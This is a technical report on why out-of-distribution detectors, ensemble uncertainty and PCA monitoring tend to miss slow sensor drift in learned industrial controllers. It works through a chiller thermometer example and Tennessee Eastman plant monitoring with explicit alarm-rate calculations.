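# Why out-of-distribution and uncertainty detectors miss slow sensor drift

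## Slow sensor drift and the detectors meant to notice it

Sensor drift is an error in an instrument's readings that grows slowly over time, even if the quantity being measured doesn't change. Thermometers, pressure transmitters, gas sensors and gyroscopes all drift, and technicians usually correct this by recalibrating them. Between calibrations, control equipment keeps acting on the readings. Sometimes that equipment includes a learned controller, a program, usually a neural network, that has learned how to turn sensor readings into actions from past data or by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

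A neural network returns an answer for any input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can guard against this by scoring how unlike the training data an input is and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. But a reading that has drifted a little is rarely unlike the training data, because the sensor gave the same value many times before, when that value was correct. The detector then raises no alarm, and the controller uses the wrong value.

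### What the controller reads and does

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller that ran the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a commercial building. Every five minutes it took in 50 sensor values, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine was on, and generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a set of 12 settings. For each candidate, it predicted the energy use and whether the plant would break any of 24 limits on future readings. It discarded the candidates predicted to break a limit and usually sent the plant the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. In live tests of three months each, the controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based controllers it was compared with.

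The controller chooses its action using only the 50 numbers, so if one is wrong, the action suits a plant in a different state. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learned controller chooses a target temperature for the water leaving a chiller and a simple feedback loop adjusts the compressor until the thermometer matches the target. Suppose the target is 42°F and the thermometer reads 1°F too high. The loop cools the water until the thermometer reads 42°F, when the water is actually at 41°F. The chiller wastes energy, but the log records a normal 42°F. If the thermometer reads 1°F too low, the water leaves at 43°F and the log still records 42°F. In both cases, the feedback loop keeps the reading that might have exposed the fault at its normal value.

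Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a controller, unlike an image classifier, influences its own future input, because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

The harm a drifted reading causes depends on the plant. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated four buildings of five zones each for 30 days. A simple rule boosted the ventilation whenever the measured CO₂ reached 1,000 parts per million, and Saad Saoud compared its decisions with those of an ideal controller that had the true concentration. The two disagreed on 2.59% of decisions at ordinary drift and 7.00% at eight times that drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed in either case. This may be partly because the wrong decisions at ordinary drift were split almost evenly between needless and missed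 boosts, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. A sensor that drifts steadily in one direction would not produce this cancellation. The buildings were also wholly synthetic.

In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations* (2025), a reinforcement-learning satellite controller could cope with random gyroscope noise of 0.1° per second, but it failed under gyroscope drift until the parameter that sets the drift was reduced to 0.0001° per second. The two parameters measure different things, so their ratio means little, but drift was clearly harder for this controller to handle.

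### The forms a sensor fault takes

In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) list wear, lost communication, maintenance work and data-processing mistakes among the causes of sensor faults. Calibration errors are probably the main source of lasting bias and drift, according to *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019). In the table, x[k] stands for the correct reading at sample k and τ for the sample at which the fault begins. The definitions of noise, drift and stuck values follow *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices.

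| Fault | Recorded value from sample τ on | Average and scatter of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | x[k] + b, with b constant | Average shifts at once, scatter unchanged |
| Slow drift | x[k] + d(k − τ), with d growing gradually | Average creeps, scatter unchanged |
| Stuck value | s, the same every time | Scatter falls to zero, level may be normal |
| Noise | x[k] + ε[k], with ε random | Average unchanged, scatter rises |
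| Dropout | None | Gap in the record |

*Time series Forecasting to detect anomalous behaviours in Multiphase Flow Meters* (2023) tests a detector on simulated faults. A model forecasts the flow meter's reading, and the detector tracks the average and scatter of the difference between forecast and reading, using thresholds learnt at the start of the record. A complete failure pushed both figures over their thresholds. A loss of precision raised the scatter but left the average at zero, and a sudden bias changed the average abruptly. Under a linear drift, the scatter stayed constant and the average rose very slowly, which could also come from a natural change in the meter's working conditions.

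Unlike a jump, slow drift has no single moment when the change shows in the readings, yet both can leave the same offset. In *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), the constant offset of one recording may be left over from drift during earlier ones. If the sensor had already drifted when the "normal" data was collected, a detector set up with that data will treat the offset as normal.

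Stuck values are hard to detect for a different reason. The constant s can lie inside the sensor's expected range, so each reading looks normal on its own and only the lack of variation is abnormal. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that a detector that looks for sudden movement will even rank a frozen sensor as healthier than a working one, since a working sensor always has some noise. A constant reading doesn't prove a fault either, because a low-resolution thermometer on a well-regulated pipe may repeat one value for hours.

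This report gives the offset (the reading minus the true value at a given moment) in units of σ, the standard deviation of the sensor's normal variation.

In Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest spike is 7.5σ and the strongest drift is 0.75σ. They chose these levels as standard stress tests and did not estimate them from plant records, but the tenfold gap gives a fair idea of how hard drift is to detect. An offset of 0.75σ is well within a healthy sensor's daily range.

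### Score, threshold and alarm rate

Detectors differ internally, but each computes a score for every time step or short window of steps, and a higher score means stronger evidence that something is wrong. Engineers run the detector on data they believe to be normal and set the alarm threshold so that only a small share of those samples exceeds it. That share, fixed in advance, is the false-alarm budget. The threshold is chosen without considering faults, and a sensor fault that keeps the score within its normal range will not trigger an alarm, however wrong the reading is.

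The sampling rate determines how many false alarms a given budget allows. Blakely uses the example of a detector that decides once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A budget of 0.1% then allows about three false alarms a day, and a budget of 1% about 29. Whether three a day is acceptable is for the control room to decide. A detector that scores one window in place of many single samples makes fewer decisions, so it raises fewer false alarms at the same percentage. These figures hold only while normal operation resembles the data used to set the threshold. A new season or a new product can change the alarm rate even when every sensor is working properly.

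Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, faulty samples tend to score as more normal than the normal ones, as happens with the frozen sensor and the movement detector.

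A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still miss nearly every faulty reading. For example, a detector might score each reading by how many standard deviations (σ) it lies above the normal average. If normal readings follow a bell curve, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09σ. When the sensor drifts until it reads 0.75σ too high, the AUROC is about 0.70, clearly better than chance, but only about 1% of the faulty readings cross the threshold.

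Over a day of 2,880 independent samples, the number of alarms rises from about three to about 28. No single alarm proves that the sensor has drifted, but the increase is a reason to send a technician. Real samples are not independent, though. Temperatures change slowly over hours, so alarms cluster, and a warm week could produce 28 alarms a day from an accurate thermometer.

### Three families of detector

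Many detectors score how unusual the input is at one moment. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the training average, after allowing for how the sensors normally vary together. Density estimates reflect how many training samples lie nearby. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings and rebuilds them, and its score is the rebuilding error, which should be small for familiar patterns. Principal component analysis, which summarises correlated sensors by a few directions of common variation, supplies two such scores, called T² and SPE. All of these can catch a small drift if it breaks a tight relation between the faulty sensor and its neighbours. Without such a relation, they have little basis for detecting it. Mittag and colleagues also note that a flexible autoencoder can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well, and that density estimates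 get worse as the number of sensors grows.

Another approach uses the uncertainty of predictive models. A network can estimate how wrong its own prediction may be (predictive uncertainty), or engineers can train several networks on the same data and measure how far their predictions spread (ensemble disagreement). Luo and colleagues' controller contains such an ensemble. Its networks share one design, but each starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. They tend to agree where training data were plentiful and diverge where data were scarce, and the controller uses the spread to steer away from actions with uncertain results. This approach can miss sensor drift. If a thermometer wrongly shows 42°F, a common reading in the training data, the networks can agree closely on a prediction for a state the plant is not in.

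A related method compares a model's forecast of the next reading with the actual reading. This works well for abrupt faults. But a drift of 0.75σ over 30 days of five-minute samples moves the reading by less than 0.0001σ per sample, and a forecast based mainly on the sensor's own last value will follow the drift.

The remaining detectors monitor data over a period of time. CUSUM and EWMA charts, which come from statistical quality control, accumulate or average small deviations until a lasting shift stands out from the noise. Other methods compute averages, slopes or ranges over a moving window. These methods are well suited to drift, but they detect it late because small deviations take many samples to add up. The choice of statistic matters as much as the delay. A constant offset doesn't change the differences between consecutive samples, so a chart of rates of change cannot detect it,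 however long it runs. A chart of the average level detects the offset, but it responds the same way to a real change in the plant.

### What a detector would need

This last difficulty affects any method that relies only on the sensor's record. The recorded value can be written as y = x + b, where x is the true quantity and b is the offset. If y rises by half a degree over a month, x may have risen, or b, or both, and the record would be the same in each case. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) separates the two in simulation. One scenario changes the physical process, and another keeps the process fixed while the link between state and measurement drifts, so the cause is known in each. In a real plant, the cause cannot be determined from y alone without some assumption about how x can behave.

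A second measurement can help detect drift. In the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on, all chillers fed one common pipe, so when a single chiller was running, its outlet thermometer and the thermometer in the pipe should have agreed. They often did not, and at one point the relation between them jumped because someone had recalibrated the chiller sensors. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels x and leaves only the difference between the two offsets. This exposes drift that neither record would show alone, but it doesn't show which thermometer is at fault, and it fails if both drift together. Even two perfect thermometers would differ slightly here because they sit at different places in the pipework.

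Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day on all the data collected so far, and they report that it learned to compensate for some miscalibration. A detector refitted on the same schedule would gradually absorb the drift into its model of normal readings, and might then raise an alarm on the day a technician recalibrated the sensor.

To distinguish a change in x from a change in b, any detector needs information besides the drifting sensor's own record. This could come from a neighbouring instrument, a physical law, a known action and its expected effect, or a trustworthy old calibration.

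## One drifting temperature reading, scored by hand

A thermometer measures the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. In normal running, its readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 42°F and a standard deviation (σ) of 1°F, so subtracting 42 gives a standardised reading x with mean 0 and σ 1. An engineer fits a straight line to n = 1,000 logged rows to predict the chiller's power draw from x. The line falls by 3 kW for each σ of warmer water, because less cooling takes less power, and the logged power scatters around the line with a standard deviation s of 2 kW. These figures are illustrative, and the calculations below treat the rows as independent.

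Now the thermometer drifts until it reads 1°F too high. The water is at 42°F, the reading is 43°F, and the line predicts 3 kW too little.

### Four scores that make one test

The simplest score is the squared distance from the training average, which is x² for one standardised reading. A density score is the negative logarithm of how common a reading was in the training data. For a bell curve, this equals x²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks readings in the same order as x².

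Ensemble disagreement needs several models. For a straight line, the engineer can draw 1,000 rows at random from the log, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this many times over (a bootstrap). The refitted lines differ a little in height and a little in slope. Because x averages zero, the two errors are independent, and each has variance s²/n. The slope error gets multiplied by x, so the variance of the predictions at x is

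s²/n + x²s²/n = s²(1 + x²)/n.

The ensemble needs resampling here because a straight line has just one best fit. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller varied only the starting weights and the order of the data, and if we did the same, every member would end up on the same line. Neural networks have many good fits, so varying only those two things still makes their predictions differ. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), this randomness of training appeared to account for most of the uncertainty that comes from limited data, with the random sampling of rows making up the rest.

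Predictive variance adds the scatter of the power readings to the uncertainty about the line, which gives s²(1 + (1 + x²)/n). *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the general form, noise variance plus gᵀΣg, where g lists how much the prediction changes with each fitted parameter and Σ holds the uncertainty in those parameters. For a line, g is (1, x) and Σ has s²/n on its diagonal, which gives the same expression.

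All four scores rise with |x| and depend on nothing else about the reading. Set each threshold so that 1% of normal readings exceed it, and all four thresholds fall at |x| = 2.576, or readings below 39.4°F and above 44.6°F. The scores have different units and sizes, but they raise the alarm on the same samples. An engineer who ran all four side by side and found them all quiet would have learned no more than from one of them. (A small ensemble spoils the match slightly. With ten refits, the disagreement is still a parabola in x, but its lowest point typically sits a few tenths of a σ to one side.)

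The budget matters a good deal. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used ensemble variance as an alarm score and set the threshold at the average uncertainty on familiar inputs plus one standard deviation. In the thermometer example, that rule would set the limit at |x| = 1.55, and about 12% of readings from a healthy sensor would exceed it.

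### How often the drifted reading raises an alarm

An offset of b shifts the bell curve of readings by b. The chance that a reading crosses a limit is then Φ(b − 2.576) + Φ(−b − 2.576), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. That chance is 1% for a healthy thermometer, 2.0% at an offset of 0.5σ, 5.8% at 1σ, and 28% at 2σ. So at 1σ about 94 readings in 100 pass without an alarm, while the power prediction is wrong by 3 kW on each of those.

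A stuck thermometer is even harder to detect. If it freezes at its current reading, there is a 99% chance that the reading is inside the limits, in which case the alarm rate stays at zero.

A user would naturally read the predictive variance as a measure of how far to trust a prediction. When x moves from 0 to 1, the variance rises by about 0.1%, from 1.001s² to 1.002s², and the error bar on the power prediction grows from 2.001 kW to 2.002 kW. The prediction itself moves by the full coefficient, 3 kW, which is one and a half times the error bar. The formula is correct, but it gives the uncertainty of the power draw for water at 43°F, where the fitted line is well determined. It includes no term for the chance that the water isn't at 43°F.

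### Whether a cleverer score would help

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the deeper problem with these scores is what they measure, not how crude they are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reading comes from some other source depends on how common the reading is under that source, divided by how common it is under normal conditions. A model of normal data provides only the denominator of this ratio.

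For a drifting thermometer, we can write down the numerator if we suppose the offset is 1σ and equally likely to be upward or downward. The ratio is then e^(−1/2) · cosh(x), where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. This ratio also depends only on |x| and rises with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more faults than a threshold on this ratio. The rule |x| > 2.576 is equivalent to such a threshold, so no test of a single reading with the same false-alarm rate can catch more than 5.8% of these faults.

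The ratio also shows that a single reading is weak evidence. At x = 1 it is 0.94, so 43°F is slightly more likely from a healthy thermometer than from one that has drifted by 1σ in an unknown direction. Even at the alarm limit, the ratio is only about 4.

Knowing the direction of the drift helps somewhat. If this type of thermometer always drifts upward, the engineer can reserve the whole 1% false-alarm rate for high readings, with a limit of 2.326, and the chance of an alarm rises to 9.2% at 1σ and 37% at 2σ. Li and colleagues use nearly this case to show that a better model of normal data need not make a better detector. Their normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and their unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. The accurate density model is centred on 0 and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The best detector comes from a model centred on minus infinity, which gives about 0.92. That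 model is absurd as a description of the data, but it ranks readings by how high they are. Choosing it requires knowing on which side of the normal data the unfamiliar data lie.

### A second thermometer

A second thermometer in the same pipework changes the result, and by how much depends on the correlation ρ between the two in normal running. For two standardised readings x₁ and x₂, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

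D² = x₂² + (x₁ − ρx₂)²/(1 − ρ²).

The second term takes the difference between x₁ and ρx₂, the value predicted from its neighbour, and divides its square by 1 − ρ², the variance that normally remains unexplained. If only x₁ drifts, by b, only this term changes, and D² rises on average by b²/(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.95, the neighbour leaves a standard deviation of only 0.31σ unexplained, and a 1σ drift is 3.2 times as large. That drift raises D² by about 10.3 on average. In normal operation D² averages 2 and its 99% limit is 9.21, so a typical drifted sample lies above the limit. With ρ = 0.3, the same drift raises D² by only about 1.1 on average, and the limit is unchanged. The table lists the chance of an alarm per sample at a 1% false-alarm rate.

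| Offset | One thermometer | Neighbour, ρ = 0.95 | Neighbour, ρ = 0.3 | Both drift, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5σ | 2.0% | 11% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 1σ | 5.8% | 63% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 2σ | 28% | over 99.9% | 23% | 21% |

The results in the ρ = 0.3 column are slightly worse than with no neighbour. The extra sensor adds its own random variation to the score, so the limit has to be higher, and the correlation is too weak to make up for this.

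A closely correlated neighbour also helps detect a stuck value. If x₁ freezes at its average, a distance score on x₁ alone never alarms. If x₁ is scored with a neighbour at ρ = 0.95, D² exceeds the limit whenever the neighbour is more than about 0.95σ from its average, which happens on roughly a third of samples. With ρ = 0.3 the alarm rate is about 0.4%, which is lower than for a healthy pair.

When both thermometers drift upward by b together, the advantage disappears. The difference x₁ − ρx₂ shifts by only 0.05b, and D² rises by 2b²/(1 + ρ), which is about 1.03 at 1σ. A tighter correlation makes the drift slightly harder to detect, because closely correlated thermometers also rise together when the water really warms. Instruments that share a power supply, a reference voltage or a calibration date could plausibly fail this way.

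A closely correlated neighbour makes the detector sensitive to small changes in the plant as well as to small drifts. Suppose that in a new season the two healthy thermometers correlate at 0.90 instead of 0.95. If the detector still uses 0.95, about 5% of normal samples cross the limit, five times the intended rate.

### Neural networks in place of the line

The same ceiling applies to learned controllers, though they are rarely linear. Any score that a network computes from x alone is a fixed function of x, so a reading of 43°F gets the same score whether or not the thermometer has drifted. If the readings follow a bell curve, no such score can detect more than 5.8% of readings at a drift of 1σ, averaged over upward and downward drifts. A network can change the shape of the region that raises no alarm, but irregularities in that shape can only lower this average.

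The linear formula is probably too optimistic beyond the edge of the training data. In the example, disagreement grows with x² without limit, so a large enough offset will certainly trigger an alarm. This isn't guaranteed for a neural ensemble. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), which compares uncertainty methods for networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement doesn't explicitly compare an input with the training inputs. Disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs only if the members happen to respond differently there. Members that have settled on similar solutions make similar mistakes, so the spread stays narrow.

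Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, similarly found that disagreement within an ensemble often levelled off or even fell as its errors grew. They trained networks on 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, kept the rest for testing, and built ensembles of 100 models in four ways, including bootstrap resampling and random starting weights. Then they stretched and compressed simulated crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with reference calculations. For diamond, where the stretched crystals hardly overlapped with the training data, most of the reference energies lay outside the ensembles' error bands.

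Ensembles have done better in other tests. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) tested a 40-member ensemble on a turbulence formula with two inputs and 80,000 training points. Outside the training range, the ensemble scored best of four methods on a measure that combines accuracy with how well the error bars match the actual errors. The carbon networks instead took descriptions of whole atomic neighbourhoods as input, so the two findings don't really conflict. An engineer would have to test the particular network to find out which behaviour it has. Pushing one input at a time well past its normal range and watching the score would be an easy first test.

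Inside the training range, an ensemble's disagreement can vary for reasons that have little to do with how familiar the input is. Grogan and colleagues illustrate this with a sine curve, where models disagree more near the peaks and troughs even though the data there are fairly dense. Disagreement can also nearly vanish, as *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) documents in both regression and classification tasks. Graph networks may be a special case, but if something similar happened in a controller, the engineer would be setting a threshold on numerical noise.

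Predictive variance is less reliable than disagreement here. Many networks learn a noise level s² that changes with the input, such as one that is higher at low load. In the thermometer example, predictive variance rises by only about 0.7% from an average reading to the alarm limit. If s² varied by even a few per cent across ordinary conditions, that variation would hide the rise, and the alarm would track the load.

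More data makes the useful part even smaller, because the uncertainty about the line shrinks as 1/n. Li and colleagues observed this in an image classifier with a probabilistic last layer. As they added normal training data, the classifier got worse at picking out unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a model with no such uncertainty estimate. For the straight line, the ranking of readings by disagreement is the same for any n, so a threshold on disagreement alone can be rescaled. However, a threshold on the total variance depends on a signal that keeps shrinking.

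*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) calls a model distance aware if its uncertainty reflects how far an input lies from the training data. A Gaussian process (a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples) has this property when it uses a standard bell-shaped measure of similarity. Ordinary classifiers lack it because their confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes. Distance awareness is a sensible fix for overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, but it doesn't help with drift. A drifted reading that lands on a common value is very close to the training data, so even a perfectly distance-aware model would correctly assign it low uncertainty.

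*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019) describes a simulated drone with a network that estimated its distance from the runway centreline from camera images. A Gaussian process learned to predict the network's error. Its uncertainty rose in fog and evening light, conditions absent from its training data, which suggests that it could serve as a run-time monitor. But its uncertainty is zero by construction on any image identical to one in its training set. If the camera mount slowly twisted, a drone off the centreline could capture the same image as a centred drone had during training, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

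### Gaps inside the training range

The calculations so far assume that the training readings follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the chiller runs in two modes, one near 41°F and one near 43°F, with a scatter of 0.2°F in each. The average is still 42°F and the overall σ is still about 1°F, but hardly any training reading lies near 42°F. The plant stays in its cool mode for the season, and the thermometer drifts upward by 1°F. The readings are now at 42°F, where x², the disagreement and the predictive variance of the straight line are all at their lowest possible values. The density score would alarm strongly as the readings crossed the gap between the modes, because 42°F is five within-mode standard deviations from either one. It would stop alarming as the drift approached 2°F and the readings reached the other mode.

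A good neural network should match the density score here. In Grogan and colleagues' sine example, the models' disagreement rises in a gap between training points and peaks near the middle. The rise is modest because every model still has to pass through the points on both sides. Several popular approximations don't achieve even that. Foong and colleagues studied Bayesian networks, which hold a probability distribution over each weight, under the common simplification that the weights vary independently. For one type with a single hidden layer and fixed input weights, they proved that the output variance must be a convex function of the input, so it can't peak between two regions where it is low.

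To see whether this mattered on real data, they sorted several public data sets by one input at a time, trained on the outer thirds and tested on the middle third. On two of the data sets, the simplified networks failed catastrophically there, while an older method that keeps track of how the weights vary together (the linearised Laplace approximation) coped well. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) followed up with randomly placed pairs of data clusters and found that the simplified networks and networks using random dropout were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

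The width of the gap matters too. In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), none of the tested models detected a gap about 0.5 wide in a variable with a range of 6, though the task was harder because the predicted quantity was changing steeply there. A thermometer with two modes half a degree apart might be similar. These tests are several years old and mostly used small networks, but their age doesn't affect the convexity proof.

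### Giving the detector more than one reading

The 5.8% ceiling applies only to a score computed from x alone. Real controllers take in dozens of sensors and their own past actions, so one could object that nobody should score a single reading. Mittag and colleagues raise the same issue with delayed readings, whose values are all ordinary. They expect detectors that score each state on its own to miss the delay, and look instead to detectors that compare the state with earlier states or with the action taken. Their test results are covered with the other controller tests.

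The reply is right. If the other inputs together explain a share R² of the normal variation in x, a drift of b raises the squared Mahalanobis distance by b²/(1 − R²). In the example with the neighbouring thermometer, R² was 0.95². An action can also make the drift easier to detect. Recent readings can too, because averaging independent readings reduces the noise but leaves the offset in place. CUSUM and EWMA charts use this effect.

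In a controlled plant, the drift may show only in the extra input, the chiller's power reading. A feedback loop that holds the drifting thermometer at its target leaves x with no offset, so any score based on x alone still triggers alarms at its ordinary 1% rate. But after an upward drift of 1°F, the water is 1°F colder than recorded, and the chiller draws 3 kW more than the line predicts. That excess is 1.5 times the normal scatter of the power readings, so a 1% limit on the difference between actual and predicted power would be crossed on about 14% of samples. A fouled condenser could raise the power by the same amount, though, so the alarm would do little to identify the faulty part.

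Adding inputs can also make drift harder to detect. Take a controller with 50 inputs, like that of Luo and colleagues, and suppose the other 49 predict the drifting thermometer as well as the close neighbour did, so that a 1σ drift still raises the squared distance by 10.3. With 50 inputs, that distance averages 50 in normal running and its 99% limit is about 76. The chance of an alarm per sample drops from 63% to roughly 10%, because the 49 healthy sensors add their own random variation to the total. PCA monitoring addresses this by splitting the score into parts. A more direct way is to predict each sensor from the others and test the 50 differences separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each test is allowed a rate of only 0.02%, which puts its limit at about 3.7 standard deviations of the unexplained part. The drifting thermometer would cross that limit on about 30% of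 samples, and the alarm would identify a specific sensor.

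## PCA monitoring of the Tennessee Eastman plant

Testing each of fifty sensors against the others is one way to keep the healthy sensors from masking a faulty one. Another is principal component analysis (PCA), which splits the readings into a part that follows the sensors' usual pattern and a part that departs from it, then scores each part separately. Researchers often test this method on the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical plant.

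*A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (Downs and Vogel, 1993) describes the Tennessee Eastman process, a model named after the company that created it. Gases A, C and D react to form liquid product G, and A, C and E react to form liquid product H. Both reactions release heat. The output passes through a condenser, a separator and a stripper, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. The model has 41 measurements and 12 valves. Most studies leave out one valve, so the usual count is 52 variables. Many also drop the 19 measurements that are chemical analyses, leaving the other 22 measurements and 11 valve signals.

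The model comes with a numbered list of 21 faults, which a researcher can switch on at a chosen moment:

- Faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, such as a change in the composition of a feed, a warmer cooling-water supply or the loss of a feed.
- Faults 8 to 12 are random variations in feed composition, feed temperature or cooling-water temperature.
- Fault 13 is a slow drift in the speed of the reactions.
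- Faults 14 and 15 are sticking valves in the cooling water of the reactor and the condenser.
- Faults 16 to 20 carry the label "unknown".
- Fault 21 is a feed valve fixed in one position.

In a widely used version of the data, each test file holds 960 samples taken three minutes apart, and the fault starts after the first 160. The detector learns from separate files of normal operation.

### From readings to two scores

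To set up PCA monitoring, an engineer first scales each sensor's training readings, taken during normal operation, to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a pressure in thousands of kilopascals doesn't outweigh a temperature in tens of degrees. The engineer then computes the correlation matrix of the scaled readings and finds its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of sensor readings, a fixed pattern in which the sensors move together, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the scaled readings along that direction. The engineer keeps the directions with the largest variance and treats the rest as residual.

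The number of principal directions to keep is a matter of judgement. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2022) kept the smallest number that explained 98% of the variance, which was 14 for the 18 sensors of a light aircraft.

A new scaled reading x then splits into two parts. With the retained directions as the columns of a matrix P, the coordinates along them are t = Pᵀx, and the residual is x̃ = x − Pt. Each part gets its own score:

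T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … and SPE = ‖x̃‖².

T² is the squared distance from normal along the retained directions, with each direction scaled by its normal variance. SPE, the squared prediction error, is the squared length of the part of a measurement that those directions don't reproduce. According to *Unsupervised High Impedance Fault Detection Using Autoencoder and Principal Component Analysis* (2023), T² covers the large normal variations, while an SPE above its limit indicates a fault that breaks the normal correlations.

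Take three sensors. Two are the thermometers from the hand calculation, which correlate at 0.95. The third is a flow meter whose readings are unrelated to either. The three directions are then easy to find. The thermometers rise and fall together with variance 1.95, the flow meter varies alone with variance 1, and the thermometers differ from each other with variance 0.05. The first two directions explain 2.95/3, or 98.3%, of the variance, so the 98% rule keeps those two. The scores are

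T² = (x₁ + x₂)²/3.9 + x₃² and SPE = (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

If the readings follow bell curves, 1% of normal samples exceed a T² of 9.21 and 1% exceed an SPE of 0.33, so running both tests raises false alarms on about 2% of normal samples. When the engineer estimates the averages and correlations from N training samples, the T² limit is a little higher and comes from the F distribution. If the readings don't follow bell curves, the engineer can take the limits from a smoothed histogram of the training scores.

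The squared Mahalanobis distance of the three readings equals T² + SPE/0.05. PCA splits that distance into two tests, so the flow meter's random variation no longer adds to the score that compares the thermometers.

### The smallest drift that must raise an alarm

In *A unified geometric approach to process and sensor fault identification and reconstruction*, Dunia and Qin write the readings under either a sensor fault or a process fault as x = x* + fξ, where x* is what the sensors would have read without the fault, ξ is a vector of length 1 giving the fault's direction, and f is the fault's size. For drift in one sensor, ξ has a 1 in that sensor's place and zeros elsewhere. For a process fault, ξ usually has nonzero entries for many sensors, because a real change in the plant affects many instruments.

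Write δ² for the SPE limit and ξ̃ for the part of ξ outside the retained directions. The residual of the faulty reading is x̃* + fξ̃. Its length is at least f‖ξ̃‖ − ‖x̃*‖, since the normal variation can at most point straight against the fault. As long as the normal part stays within its own limit, ‖x̃*‖ ≤ δ, SPE must exceed δ² whenever

f‖ξ̃‖ > 2δ.

One δ covers the limit itself and the other covers the worst case of cancellation. For T², with limit τ², the same argument works after dividing each retained coordinate by its standard deviation. Detection is certain when

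f‖Λ^(−1/2)Pᵀξ‖ > 2τ,

where Λ holds the retained eigenvalues on its diagonal. The argument needs only a score that is a squared length. Mnassri, El Adel and Ouladsine, in *Generalization and analysis of sufficient conditions for PCA-based fault detectability and isolability*, extend it to any score of that kind, including the index that Yue and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, built from SPE and T² together.

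A drift of constant rate r has size f = rk after k samples, so SPE is certain to detect it after 2δ/(r‖ξ̃‖) samples. The T² formula can be converted to a detection time in the same way. A drift of 0.025σ a day, for example, reaches 0.75σ after 30 days.

| What drifts | Certain detection by SPE | Certain detection by T² |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer 1 alone | 1.63σ, day 65 | 12.0σ, day 480 |
| Both thermometers equally | Never | 6.0σ, day 240 |
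| Flow meter alone | Never | 6.1σ, day 243 |

SPE cannot detect a flow meter drift of any size. The drift direction ξ = (0, 0, 1) lies entirely in the span of the retained directions, so ξ̃ is zero and the drift leaves SPE unchanged. No other sensor provides a check on the flow meter, so PCA treats all variation in its readings as normal. T² responds only once the offset is far outside the meter's ordinary range.

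SPE often exceeds its limit before the times at which an alarm is certain. It does so on half of all samples by day 33, when thermometer 1 is 0.81σ off, and on 72% of samples at 1σ. The alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2% at an offset of 0.16σ, after about six days. At one sample every five minutes, alarms rise from roughly three a day to six. An engineer who counted them over a week or two might notice the increase if the plant were otherwise steady.

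The number of retained directions determines which sensor drifts are hard to detect. If the engineer kept only the first direction, SPE would include the flow meter's variation, and its limit would rise from 0.33 to about 6.7. A flow meter drift of 5.2σ would then be certain to raise an SPE alarm. But the drift in thermometer 1 needed to guarantee an alarm would rise from 1.63σ to 7.3σ, because the flow meter's ordinary noise would hide most disagreements between the thermometers. A rule based on explained variance sets the number of directions without regard to which sensors the controller depends on most.

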